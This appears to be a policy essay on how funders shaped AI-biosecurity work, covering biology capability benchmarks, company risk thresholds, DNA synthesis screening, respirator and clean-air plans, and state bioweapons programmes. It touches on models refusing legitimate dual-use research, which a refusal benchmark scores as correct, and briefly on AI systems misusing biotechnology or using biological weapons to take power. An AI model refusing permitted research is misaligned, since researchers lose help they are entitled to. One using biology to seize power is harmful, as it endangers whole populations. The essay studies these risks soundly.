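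WMDP's acknowledgements list no Open Philanthropy grant for the work. They mention a doctoral fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, for one author and support from the MATS training programme for two others. However, the Center for AI Safety, which led the work, and SecureBio both had large grants from Open Philanthropy, so some of its money probably reached WMDP through salaries.

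LAB-Bench, also from 2024, was designed to measure how useful a model would be as a research assistant, rather than how dangerous it might be. It was made by FutureHouse, a non-profit that wants to build AI systems able to do science largely by themselves. The questions cover reading figures, searching the literature, working with DNA sequences and finding a deliberate mistake in a laboratory protocol. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* (2024) records an award of $2,946,250 in March 2024 for tests of how well language models do biology research. Open Philanthropy's notice of the same title lists the grant under risks from advanced AI and records that it came through an open call for tests of AI agents. Neither notice names LAB-Bench, but the dates and description fit. Such a test would be useful both for developing AI that can do biology and for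 assessing the risks of that ability.

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, to test AI models for dangerous knowledge. Virologists wrote questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories, often with a picture, and tried to make sure nobody could find the answers online. Many questions deliberately draw on tacit knowledge, or at least the part that people can put into words.

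Open Philanthropy's $4 million in general support for SecureBio, awarded five months before the test appeared, may have paid for some of this. Its grants for testing were much smaller. One of $18,550 paid for an online dashboard of AI models' scores. Another, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), gave $37,000 to measure how well a group of experts does on the virology test. That was a good use of money, because the usual comparison is with a virologist working alone. If groups had done far better, the claim that AI beats virologists would have looked much less impressive.

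### What a score means

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The score is low partly because of how the questions are marked. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and respondents get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones.

If a question has six statements and errors are assumed to be independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get the whole question right about 23% of the time. At 90% per statement, the score rises to 53%. A model that scores more than twice as high as an expert may therefore be right about individual statements only slightly more often. Requiring every statement to be right makes guessing nearly useless, since random guesses on all six succeed about once in 64 tries.

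Comparisons with experts also depend on the test conditions. The experts in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had at most half an hour for each question and couldn't consult colleagues. People troubleshooting a real experiment can take days and ask colleagues for help. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a newer SecureBio test of how well models complete tasks with software, acknowledges that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert. Its experts had biology PhDs and at least two years of programming experience, and it required code for tasks that biologists would normally do with a dedicated design tool.

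### Scores since 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the virology test, 43.8%. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's report about the model. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release that month and found that the model beat all the expert scores on the written tests and had strong but less conclusive results on tasks done with software.

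Open-weight models are at a similar level. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 such models on four SecureBio tests. The virology scores come from a 2026 version of the test and cover only its 107 questions without images, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | 13 open-weight models |
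|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 43% to 59% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Troubleshooting in virology | 21% | Best: 56% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 48% to 61% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | Best: 48% |

Every model beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, so passing that mark no longer distinguishes the models. The models also rank differently from test to test. Reflection AI's model, Beam, came first on pathogens and eighth on molecular biology, but eleventh on both software tasks it attempted from *ABC-Bench*. A SecureBio researcher explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each test is meant to measure one specific capability. These results suggest that people should not average the scores into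 a single measure of danger.

Test makers have responded to high scores by writing harder questions. Most of WMDP and LAB-Bench was too easy for the best models by mid-2025. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) replaced multiple choice with open answers and made models find the relevant paper or database entry themselves. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points. The researchers, most of whom now work at the company Edison Scientific, acknowledge that the new test still leaves out laboratory work.

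### From scores to company policy

AI companies use the results of biology tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of three companies' biological thresholds.

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | A recent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using known weapons | Significant help to threat actors such as expert-backed teams, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | Mythos 5.1 (2026): past the lower, short of the upper |
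| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can do all the work itself | GPT-5.5 (2026): treated as past the lower, with tests meant to rule out the upper |
| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe harm | None published | Gemini 3 Pro (2025): below the threshold |

OpenAI names novices, Anthropic describes people not far above that level, and Google refers to resources without mentioning training. Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper thresholds concern experts, while their lower thresholds concern uplift to novices. Anthropic nevertheless counted the virology test, which compares a model with virologists, among its tests for the lower threshold. Presumably it reasoned that a beginner who could consult a virologist would get further than one working alone. That is plausible,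 but the beginner would still have to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers.

OpenAI's definition measures help relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a new model could cross the threshold without being any more useful than the models people already have.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards while unsure whether their models were dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would take precautions anyway. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that such assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would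 make a weapon.

Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Its 2026 policy calls for a "compelling argument" that there is no significant increase in risk, and Anthropic makes that judgement in its report on each model. Anterola and colleagues note that in the report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found even the lower threshold hard to judge. It wrote that "many models already" gave significant help on a literal reading of the upper threshold, but it thought this reading missed the risks the policy was about.

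Since then, the harder decisions have been about experts. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then asked whether Mythos 5.1 could functionally replace rare expert talent and concluded, with some uncertainty, that it could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May 2026 and involved designing RNA sequences. An expert would contribute much more than that to a weapons programme.

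SecureBio also uses a set of prompts called BioTIER to test whether models refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, which suggests that its caution rarely hinders legitimate users. But of the 398 high-risk prompts in the version Reflection AI used, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. BioTIER counts refusing those prompts as correct, so its score doesn't penalize a model for refusing to help a virologist with such research.

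### Knowledge and laboratory success

Ho and Berg argued that these tests are much better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. A model that fails them probably adds little risk, but passing doesn't show that a model would help anyone build a weapon. Li and colleagues had made the same point about WMDP when they published it.

Some of the problems are in the questions. Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. In LAB-Bench's protocol questions, the model has to find an error that the test makers inserted into a published method, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. The virology test is considerably better, but no written test measures manual skill or whether someone can get access to a laboratory without attracting attention. Anterola and colleagues found that existing tests mostly cover the stages of an attack where information is the obstacle.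 They considered the evidence too limited to support a common numerical threshold for biology.

The case for the tests is mostly practical. They are cheap to run and use the same questions for every model, so anyone can compare companies or follow progress over time. Ho and Berg also doubted that manual skill matters as much as some sceptics say, because virologists don't single it out as the main obstacle. They did not think the tests were strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build weapons, but they thought Anthropic was still largely right to take precautions.

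This seems right as a defence of precaution in 2025. A warning is useful even if it comes too early, if someone then checks whether the danger is real. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* warned against requiring companies to carry out assessments that lack validity or rigour, and that warning matters more now that nearly every capable model passes the tests. The null result of the Cambridge trial had already shown that a gap between test scores and practice was likely.

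Reflection AI found signs of a gap between models' test scores and what novices could do with their help, even in a written planning task. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Both models had scored about 60% on the pathogen test, nearly twice the expert reference score, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero for their plans.

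The company's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help goes too far, because the trial had no comparison group working with only the internet. Refusals may also have held some participants back, especially with Beam. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, while the other nine averaged about one point. A median score of zero offers little reassurance if the danger comes from a few unusually capable people.

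### The Hewlett grant

On 12 September 2026 the Hewlett Foundation awarded $3.4 million to Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia and his colleagues to study this gap. According to the UVA School of Data Science, they will recruit about 150 students in fields such as biology, from advanced undergraduates to first-year graduate students. The researchers will randomly assign the students to write or correct laboratory protocols using either an advanced AI model or a web search. Signature Science, a contractor that will not know who used AI, will then score the protocols and try to carry them out with harmless organisms.

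Because professionals do the physical work, the study can separate the quality of the instructions from the skill of the person following them, which was hard to do in the Cambridge trial. But it won't show what beginners can do with good instructions, and biology students fall somewhere between complete novices and experts.

The announced design also has a weakness. Turner wants to know how well test scores predict what a person can do with a model, but comparing one model with a web search can only show whether that model helps. To find out whether higher scores go with better protocols, the team would need several models with different scores, and dividing 150 students among them would leave small groups. The team will also test whether developers can remove risky knowledge without making a model less useful, which is the other purpose of WMDP.

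It is perhaps slightly worrying that Hewlett is paying for this work and Open Philanthropy isn't. Open Philanthropy gave FutureHouse nearly $3 million to create tests, while its one grant specifically for checking the virology test's human comparison was $37,000. A funder that believes a danger is coming will naturally want to measure how close it is, and may feel less need to ask whether the tests measure it well. Others in the field had asked, however. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio had already helped pay for the Cambridge trial, and in 2025 Anthropic said it was funding longer studies of laboratory skill.

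Hewlett did not help to establish these tests, so sceptics will have less reason to suspect the funder if Turner's team finds that scores predict real success. If the team finds the opposite, Hewlett will have no earlier grant to justify. Open Philanthropy could have got much of that benefit by paying for a study and letting a critic run it.

### Where the demand came from

AI companies wanted biological tests before Open Philanthropy paid for the best-known public ones. Anthropic published its policy on dangerous capabilities in 2023, and OpenAI first published its own that December. The FutureHouse grant and WMDP both followed in March 2024. The WMDP paper gave as one reason for its benchmark that companies and governments were already developing evaluations but kept them private and tested only a few scenarios.

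Governments then made it harder for companies to avoid testing. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and the European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB-53, have since made parts of that promise legally binding. Philanthropy therefore didn't create the demand for tests, though people it funded had helped spread the worry about novices that companies wrote into their thresholds. Its money had more effect on the supply, because companies with release dates to meet will use tests that already exist, and those came largely from organisations Open Philanthropy supported.

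Without that money, companies would probably have relied more on their own private tests, which are harder to trust. Ho and Berg describe a trial for Claude Opus 4 in which Anthropic set the threshold for significant extra risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain whether its scale went that high. Outsiders can at least argue about WMDP's questions. SecureBio's independence is less clear, as it now also has a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, though it says in *Building a three-day early warning* that the grant does not influence its evaluations.

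The tests could produce results that contradicted a funder's fears, and early results did. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, scored below even Anthropic's most conservative biological thresholds. But each generation of models scores higher, so these reassuring results were bound to end. Once models had passed the tests for helping novices, companies turned to tests for helping experts. Anthropic and OpenAI had already set upper thresholds for experts when the first models reached the lower ones, so this change wasn't invented to sustain the alarm.

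Companies' claims about risk still don't depend on scores alone. Anthropic and OpenAI treated high scores as a reason for caution even when they had no proof of danger. Reflection AI's model scored highest of the 13 on the pathogen test, but the company rated its biological risk as limited, partly because other open models were about as capable. By that standard, a high score no longer counts against releasing a model once several competitors have matched it.

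## DNA synthesis screening and physical defences

Donors have backed two kinds of defence that don't depend on knowing how dangerous an AI model is. Synthesis screening makes it harder to obtain the DNA for a dangerous virus, wherever the idea for the virus came from. Masks, clean air and early warning protect people from a pathogen that already exists. An earlier foundation, the DNA industry and the US government had developed most of the screening system before these donors began funding it. Open Philanthropy played a much larger part in the plan to protect whole populations with simple equipment.

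### How screening works

A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it online from a company that makes DNA to specification. If the company screens its orders, software compares the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Many matches are innocent, because vaccine researchers need such sequences and harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones. An employee therefore reviews each match and decides whether to ship the order, ask for more information or refuse.

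The company also verifies the customer's identity and checks whether they have a plausible use for the DNA. It keeps a record of the order so that investigators can trace it later. Together, the customer and sequence checks can catch both suspicious buyers whose sequences look harmless and dangerous orders from buyers who look respectable.

Screening depends heavily on which sequences are in the database. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs* on the 2024 US rules, suppliers were supposed to try to flag any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even one from an organism the government doesn't regulate. A longer list catches more, but it also produces more false alarms, and reviewing them costs a small company proportionally more than a large one.

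Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on site. No supplier sees what they make, so any check has to be built into the machine.

### Sloan's study and the first rules

All of this was under discussion by 2007. *Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007) reported on a 20-month study, funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, that included three expert workshops and a large meeting of officials and scientists. The researchers counted at least 45 companies worldwide that could supply DNA the length of a gene or longer. They were worried about terrorism, which had become a pressing subject after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, and their argument did not involve AI.

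*Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance* identified three places to intervene: the companies that sell DNA, the owners of benchtop machines, and the users and their institutions. For each, it compared several policies by how much safety they would add and how much trouble they would cause. It made no recommendations and reported finding no "magic bullets".

Sloan's funding drew a complaint similar to the one Lentzos later made about Open Philanthropy. ETC Group, which campaigned against what it called "extreme genetic engineering", objected in *Syns of Omission* (2007) that the study ignored wider social concerns about how fast the technology was spreading. Two of the study's four authors worked at the J. Craig Venter Institute, which was trying to build synthetic genomes, so it isn't surprising that they asked how to make the technology safe rather than whether to slow it down. Sloan's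 choice of researchers was already narrowing the question ten years before Open Philanthropy's large biosecurity grants.

In 2009 several large DNA makers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. That November the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance, citing the risk that people "with ill intent" might exploit commercial DNA synthesis (*Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, 2009). The final version, published in 2010, was voluntary. Open Philanthropy's staff began looking into biosecurity three years later, in 2013.

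### From advice to requirement

Screening stayed voluntary in the United States for more than a decade. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) records that the industry updated its standards in 2017 and the government finalised new guidance in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then made the guidance a condition of federal research funding. The White House science office (OSTP) presented its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to "manage the risks of AI". Garfinkel and colleagues' proposal thus became a requirement largely because of AI, although their case for it had not relied on AI.

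In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as stricter than the earlier version. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

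Much of the policy corresponds to options from the Sloan study.

| Option in 2007 | US policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies must screen orders with approved software | Required, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| A biosafety officer vouches for each customer | Suppliers verify customers themselves |
| Companies store information about customers and orders | Required for at least eight years |
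| Owners must register or license benchtop synthesizers | New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised |

The policy's main gap is that it doesn't require suppliers to screen privately funded buyers, though they may choose to. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to more of the market, and NTI wants Congress to combine them.

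Support for mandatory screening extends far beyond the donors. Large American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, because firms that screen have to compete with firms that save money by not screening. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, makes that commercial argument. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calling for a mandatory law, and HEAL Security, a site that reposted it, describes backing from the heads of major AI companies and from AI sceptics. AI companies have an obvious reason to favour screening, since other companies have to carry it out. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins center, lists industry support among the sources of screening's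 political momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

Other countries have moved more slowly. The magazine Big Think reported in early 2026 that Britain's 2024 screening guidance was voluntary, though the government had said it would make screening mandatory if necessary. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act contains screening safeguards. Hopkins expects American rules to spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them.

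### What later donors added

Donors since Sloan have mostly paid for tools, standards and advocacy. SecureDNA, the foundation Kevin Esvelt is affiliated with, offers free screening software. NTI, whose work on catastrophic biological risk Open Philanthropy supported, helped create the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which maintains a free open-source tool called the Common Mechanism. Free tools remove a real obstacle for small suppliers, the cost of screening software.

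Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the Cambridge trial, now runs its own programme. Its staff set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want "strategic ambiguity", so that an attacker can't easily find out which suppliers would let an order through.

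The last target matters because screening offers little protection against an attacker who knows which suppliers wouldn't stop a dangerous order. Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers screen orders, and 90% of those 80 recognise a dangerous one. Then 72 suppliers would stop it and 28 wouldn't. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being stopped, but one who knew which 28 to use would not be stopped. Outsiders also find it harder to judge whether screening works, because nobody can safely publish a list of the suppliers that failed.

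Published tests have found gaps in DNA synthesis screening. Esvelt's group reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped it pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers, though this work depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

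Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because scientists have become better at assembling DNA from short pieces. They also write that AI agents may make many current protocols inadequate until someone patches them. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

### One step among many

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report on the new US policy, includes reservations from some of the people closest to screening. Drew Endy, who co-wrote the Sloan study, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for it. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he wanted it to cover privately funded buyers and worried about orders too short to trigger a check.

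Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected more broadly that screening guards against only one way of making a dangerous pathogen, since scientists can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. The new rules also won't cover many benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages makers to buy them back but doesn't require it. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Gronvall works at the center that Open Philanthropy did most to expand, so its funding evidently didn't stop her from saying that one of the field's favourite policies has limits.

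The usual reply is that making any one step harder lowers the chance of the whole attack. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that even someone with terrifying instructions from an AI model still has to obtain physical materials. This is right, but the benefit of screening depends on what share of attackers would need to order DNA. If half would, and screening stopped 72% of those, it would prevent 36% of attacks. That would be an excellent result for a fairly cheap measure, though most attacks would still go ahead.

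Snyder-Beattie doesn't expect screening to be enough either. He noted that the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after 2001, while a laboratory recreated a related virus for roughly $100,000, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Even if evading screening and acquiring expertise made the attack ten times as expensive, the ratio would still be 1,000 to 1. He concluded that the defender needs something much cheaper than a vaccine for each threat.

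### Masks, clean air and early warning

His alternative appears in the essay *The four pillars*, which starts from the weakness of preparing for pathogens one at a time. Developing a vaccine or drug for each known family of viruses is a sensible approach to natural disease, but a determined attacker can choose a pathogen outside those families or alter one within them. However, every pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and there are only a few ways in. Water, food and skin are comparatively easy to protect. Air is the hardest because people have to keep breathing.

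The essay's pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and drugs or vaccines developed once the threat is known. For protective equipment, Snyder-Beattie favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters. It typically has a protection factor above 100, so fewer than one in 100 particles gets through. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one, the protection factors multiply, and only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them.

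Masks protect less in practice because people take them off. Someone who removes a mask with a protection factor of 100 for just 1% of their time near an infected person gets 1% of the full exposure while unmasked and about another 1% while masked, so the real protection factor is about 50. Snyder-Beattie answers that people will be careful when infection means certain death, and that they will have safe places to eat and sleep. That seems plausible for the extreme scenario he has in mind. Masks would also filter a less lethal pathogen, but people might wear them less carefully. A disease that killed one in 100 of the people it infected could still kill tens of millions, and the COVID-19 pandemic gives little reason to expect perfect discipline against it.

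The plan is cheap by government standards, though some of the figures assume prices that manufacturers would still have to reach. The essay's budget is less than $500 million for 30 million masks, enough for America's critical workers. That is under $17 each, while the current price it gives is $20 to $80. At $50 each, the masks would cost $1.5 billion. In the interview, Snyder-Beattie was counting on a price of $10 or even $5, and some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for less than $5. At $10, a mask for every American would cost about $3.4 billion, or about $170 million a year over a 20-year shelf life, compared with the roughly $10 billion he says the country spends annually on missile defence.

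For buildings, the essay discusses air filters, far-UVC light and glycol vapour, which kills germs in the air and appears very safe to breathe. American factories already produce enough of one glycol to treat all the country's industrial floorspace continuously. A more speculative idea is a guidebook for turning an ordinary building into a clean room within two weeks, using household materials.

Early detection relies mainly on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without looking for a particular germ. The aim is to detect any new pathogen about a month before it has infected most people. If infections double every three days, they go from 0.1% of the population to just over half in nine doublings, or 27 days. The system therefore has to detect the pathogen when roughly one person in 1,000 has been infected, possibly before anyone feels ill.

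None of this reasoning requires AI. When Wiblin asked whether AI was why he wanted the plan in place within two and a half years, Snyder-Beattie answered "Possibly". He thought it could be done in that time anyway, and that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up weapons development was a reason to hurry. The null result in the Cambridge trial therefore hardly affects the case for masks. The plan would still be useful if the funder turned out to be wrong about AI, which is a strength, but this also gives the funder little reason to change course after a reassuring finding about AI.

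The plan depends heavily on beliefs about which disasters are likely. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie attributes over 99% of the biological risk of human extinction to technology. He also attributes more than 95% of the risk to attacks on human bodies and under 5% to attacks on crops. He told Wiblin that the chance of a biological catastrophe threatening human survival was perhaps 1% to 3%. He supports the breakdown with physical arguments, such as how slowly crop diseases spread, but the overall probability is a judgement. He wrote that he wanted to share his worldview "rather than trying to persuade a skeptical audience". *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a forum post making a similar case for masks and clean air, describes its risk figures as made up.

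### What the 2026 call asked for

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), which closed in May 2026, lists 28 example projects based on this worldview under four headings: six on masks and clean air, seven on technical safeguards, ten on policy and advocacy, and five on recruiting and connecting people. They range from a cheap device for counting particles inside a mask to a series of investigative articles in a reputable publication.

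AI is prominent in the justification for the call. Besides the worry about people using AI to develop weapons, Coefficient Giving (2026) warned that AI systems might themselves use biotechnology harmfully. It separately mentioned mirror bacteria, which well-meaning scientists might create. But only eight of the call's 28 examples involve AI models, and seven of those are under technical safeguards. Funding masks, air cleaners and advocacy on mirror life would make just as much sense to someone who thought chatbots were useless to an attacker. AI seems to have made the programme larger and faster, but to have had less influence on most of what it funds.

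On AI, the call is more specific about the answer the funder is looking for. It asks for "rule-in" evaluations, which could establish that a model is dangerous, and suggests testing whether AI helps experts work on novel dangerous pathogens. The results should be "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". Such studies would fill gaps left by the written tests and the novice trials. But the call opened a couple of months after the null result for novices, and it asked for the same kind of study on experts, for whom the funder had more reason to expect a positive result.

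Two other examples could produce reassuring results. One is about whether particular biological datasets are really what holds AI models back, and the other is about how quickly open-weight models are catching up. No example covers why past attackers failed, how often a lack of information stopped them, or whether the threat model itself is right. Applicants could still propose such a project, because the call accepts ideas outside its categories, but according to the call those ideas are less likely to succeed.

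The examples also omit ordinary vaccines, accidents with known pathogens and efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. These omissions reflect the funder's focus on the worst cases. Scharfman and Strahle note that the treaty's support unit has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million, about 2% of what the funder expected to give away in 2026.

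More surprisingly, the call puts several of the funder's own pillars outside its core priorities. Applicants working on metagenomic detection, far-UVC or broadly useful drugs are "much less likely" to get a grant. Snyder-Beattie put drugs last because scientists can develop them after a crisis starts, whereas masks have to be stockpiled beforehand. The call proposes lobbying governments to pay for detection. The OpenAI Foundation has also given SecureBio a grant for detecting outbreaks, and Blueprint Biosecurity's *Request for Proposals* offers money for detection methods that work on any pathogen. Coefficient Giving funds Blueprint, so some of Coefficient's money may reach detection anyway.

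### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK Cabinet Office wrote that AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity", which is very close to Coefficient Giving's wording, but the government chose different defences. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, both outside the core of Coefficient Giving's call. The announcement does not mention masks or clean air.

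Part of the explanation may be who is contributing. The government's £100 million could buy almost anything, but the companies' computing credits and model access can't be used to buy physical equipment such as respirators. A laboratory that gets up to two-thirds of its backing in this form will naturally look for problems that AI models can help with, such as designing drugs or analysing sequence data. Donors can therefore steer a research agenda without stating any view about threats. The companies also get to show the benefits of products that the government says create new biological risks.

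The government may also be doing its usual work, since health departments already run disease surveillance and buy vaccines. It plans to make the lab an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and hopes philanthropists will add money. As Stan noted, the announcement named no director, site or start date, so it is too early to say whether the lab will contradict anyone. The announcement does show that a funder can accept the AI threat model without adopting the four pillars.

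### Where the ideas came from

Sloan's researchers, the DNA industry and US officials had developed the idea of DNA synthesis screening before Open Philanthropy arrived, and governments and companies have continued to support it for their own reasons. The free screening tools and the campaign for binding rules probably came earlier because of donors. Without donors, the United States might well still have voluntary guidance, but that guidance would also have been about screening.

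The parts of the physical plan are also old. Hospitals have long filtered the air around patients without working immune systems, armies fit filters to their tanks, and Finland and Switzerland have built enough shelters for their citizens. Snyder-Beattie credits the main strategic idea to Carl Shulman, a researcher who argued in 2020 that a society made rich by advanced AI could afford to seal itself off from any pathogen. Open Philanthropy added the argument that ordinary equipment might provide much of this protection now, and paid people to work on it. Almost nobody else was funding this version of the plan, which was meant for threats that could cause civilisation to collapse. Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked full-time on strategies for the worst cases. 80,000 Hours told its listeners that his team thought the plan could cut those risks by at least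 half. Scharfman and Strahle's strategy for newcomers to the field now builds on the four pillars.

Both programmes include work that could produce results unfavourable to the funder. A supplier can fail a screening test, and a nasal spray or a home-made air filter can fail in the laboratory. The ranking of threats is much less open to this kind of test. Snyder-Beattie based the four pillars heavily on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, and he cites a 132-page report by Richards, his own colleague, for the view that humanity could survive the loss of its crops. The research may be excellent, but the organisation choosing what to fund also produced much of the evidence for its choice. A funded, independent team could check that research for a small fraction of the price of the masks.

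The screening advocates have done well at adjusting their claims to fit the findings. Monrad and colleagues responded to bad news about short DNA fragments and AI by changing their technical plans, and said they might give lower priority to measures they had long championed. Snyder-Beattie has also changed his mind, though less straightforwardly. He wrote that the more he learned, the less likely it seemed to him that a pathogen could directly kill everyone. He now places most of the existential risk in indirect routes, such as a virus that leaves too few survivors to rebuild industry or an AI system that uses biological weapons to take power. Those routes may well be more serious, but he acknowledges that they are also harder to rule out, and the case for the programme remained after it lost what had been its most dramatic argument.

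## State weapons programmes

Masks and clean air would protect people from a government's weapon as well as from an amateur's, but most research on AI and biological weapons has been about amateurs. Critics of the donors think governments should have been the priority, because they ran the largest biological weapons programmes on record and some probably still have programmes. The grant record supports only part of this criticism. Open Philanthropy paid millions of dollars to people who work on state weapons, but there is very little research by anyone on what AI would add to a state programme.

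### The case for putting states first

A government can give a weapons programme trained virologists, secure laboratories, test ranges and years for trial and error, all of which participants in the novice trials lacked or had to be given. Cross and Carus, two veteran researchers on biological warfare, report in their October 2025 article *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use of biological weapons.

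Lentzos made the best-known version of the argument in 2017, after Bill Gates warned that terrorists could kill 30 million people with a disease such as smallpox. She granted that terrorists might conceivably produce a viable pathogen, but argued that they would still have to turn it into a weapon. She added that terrorists tend to stick to weapons with a track record, and that few have considered biological ones. She thought Gates was doing harm by drawing the attention of the media and policymakers to amateurs.

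In her account, states had been held back by the strong norm against biological weapons, which rests on treaties of 1925 and 1972, and by the weapons' lack of military usefulness. She feared that both restraints were weakening. New techniques might make attacks more precise and harder to trace, and governments increasingly fight covertly. She proposed modernising the 1972 treaty, responding collectively to violations, improving investigations of suspected attacks, and building biodefences open enough that nobody mistakes them for weapons programmes.

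The historical record mostly supports her view of terrorists. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recalls that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit after the September 2001 attacks, and suggests that officials who knew the record of such groups might have been more sceptical. Recent evidence also seems to support her prediction that states might use biology covertly and on a small scale. INSS's *The Recent Rash of Biotechnology Risks*, a February 2026 commentary from a US military research institute, describes a finding by European governments, which Russia denies, that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was apparently poisoned with epibatidine, a rare neurotoxin.

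The argument is weaker on how much states want these weapons. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most had fewer than 100 staff and no effective weapon. They think states lost interest mainly because the weapons were of little use, and less because of the norm against them, since governments readily sign treaties against weapons they don't want. In their view, better biology won't start an arms race unless it makes the weapons more useful to governments. They see little reason to expect that at present, though Lentzos thought it might well happen.

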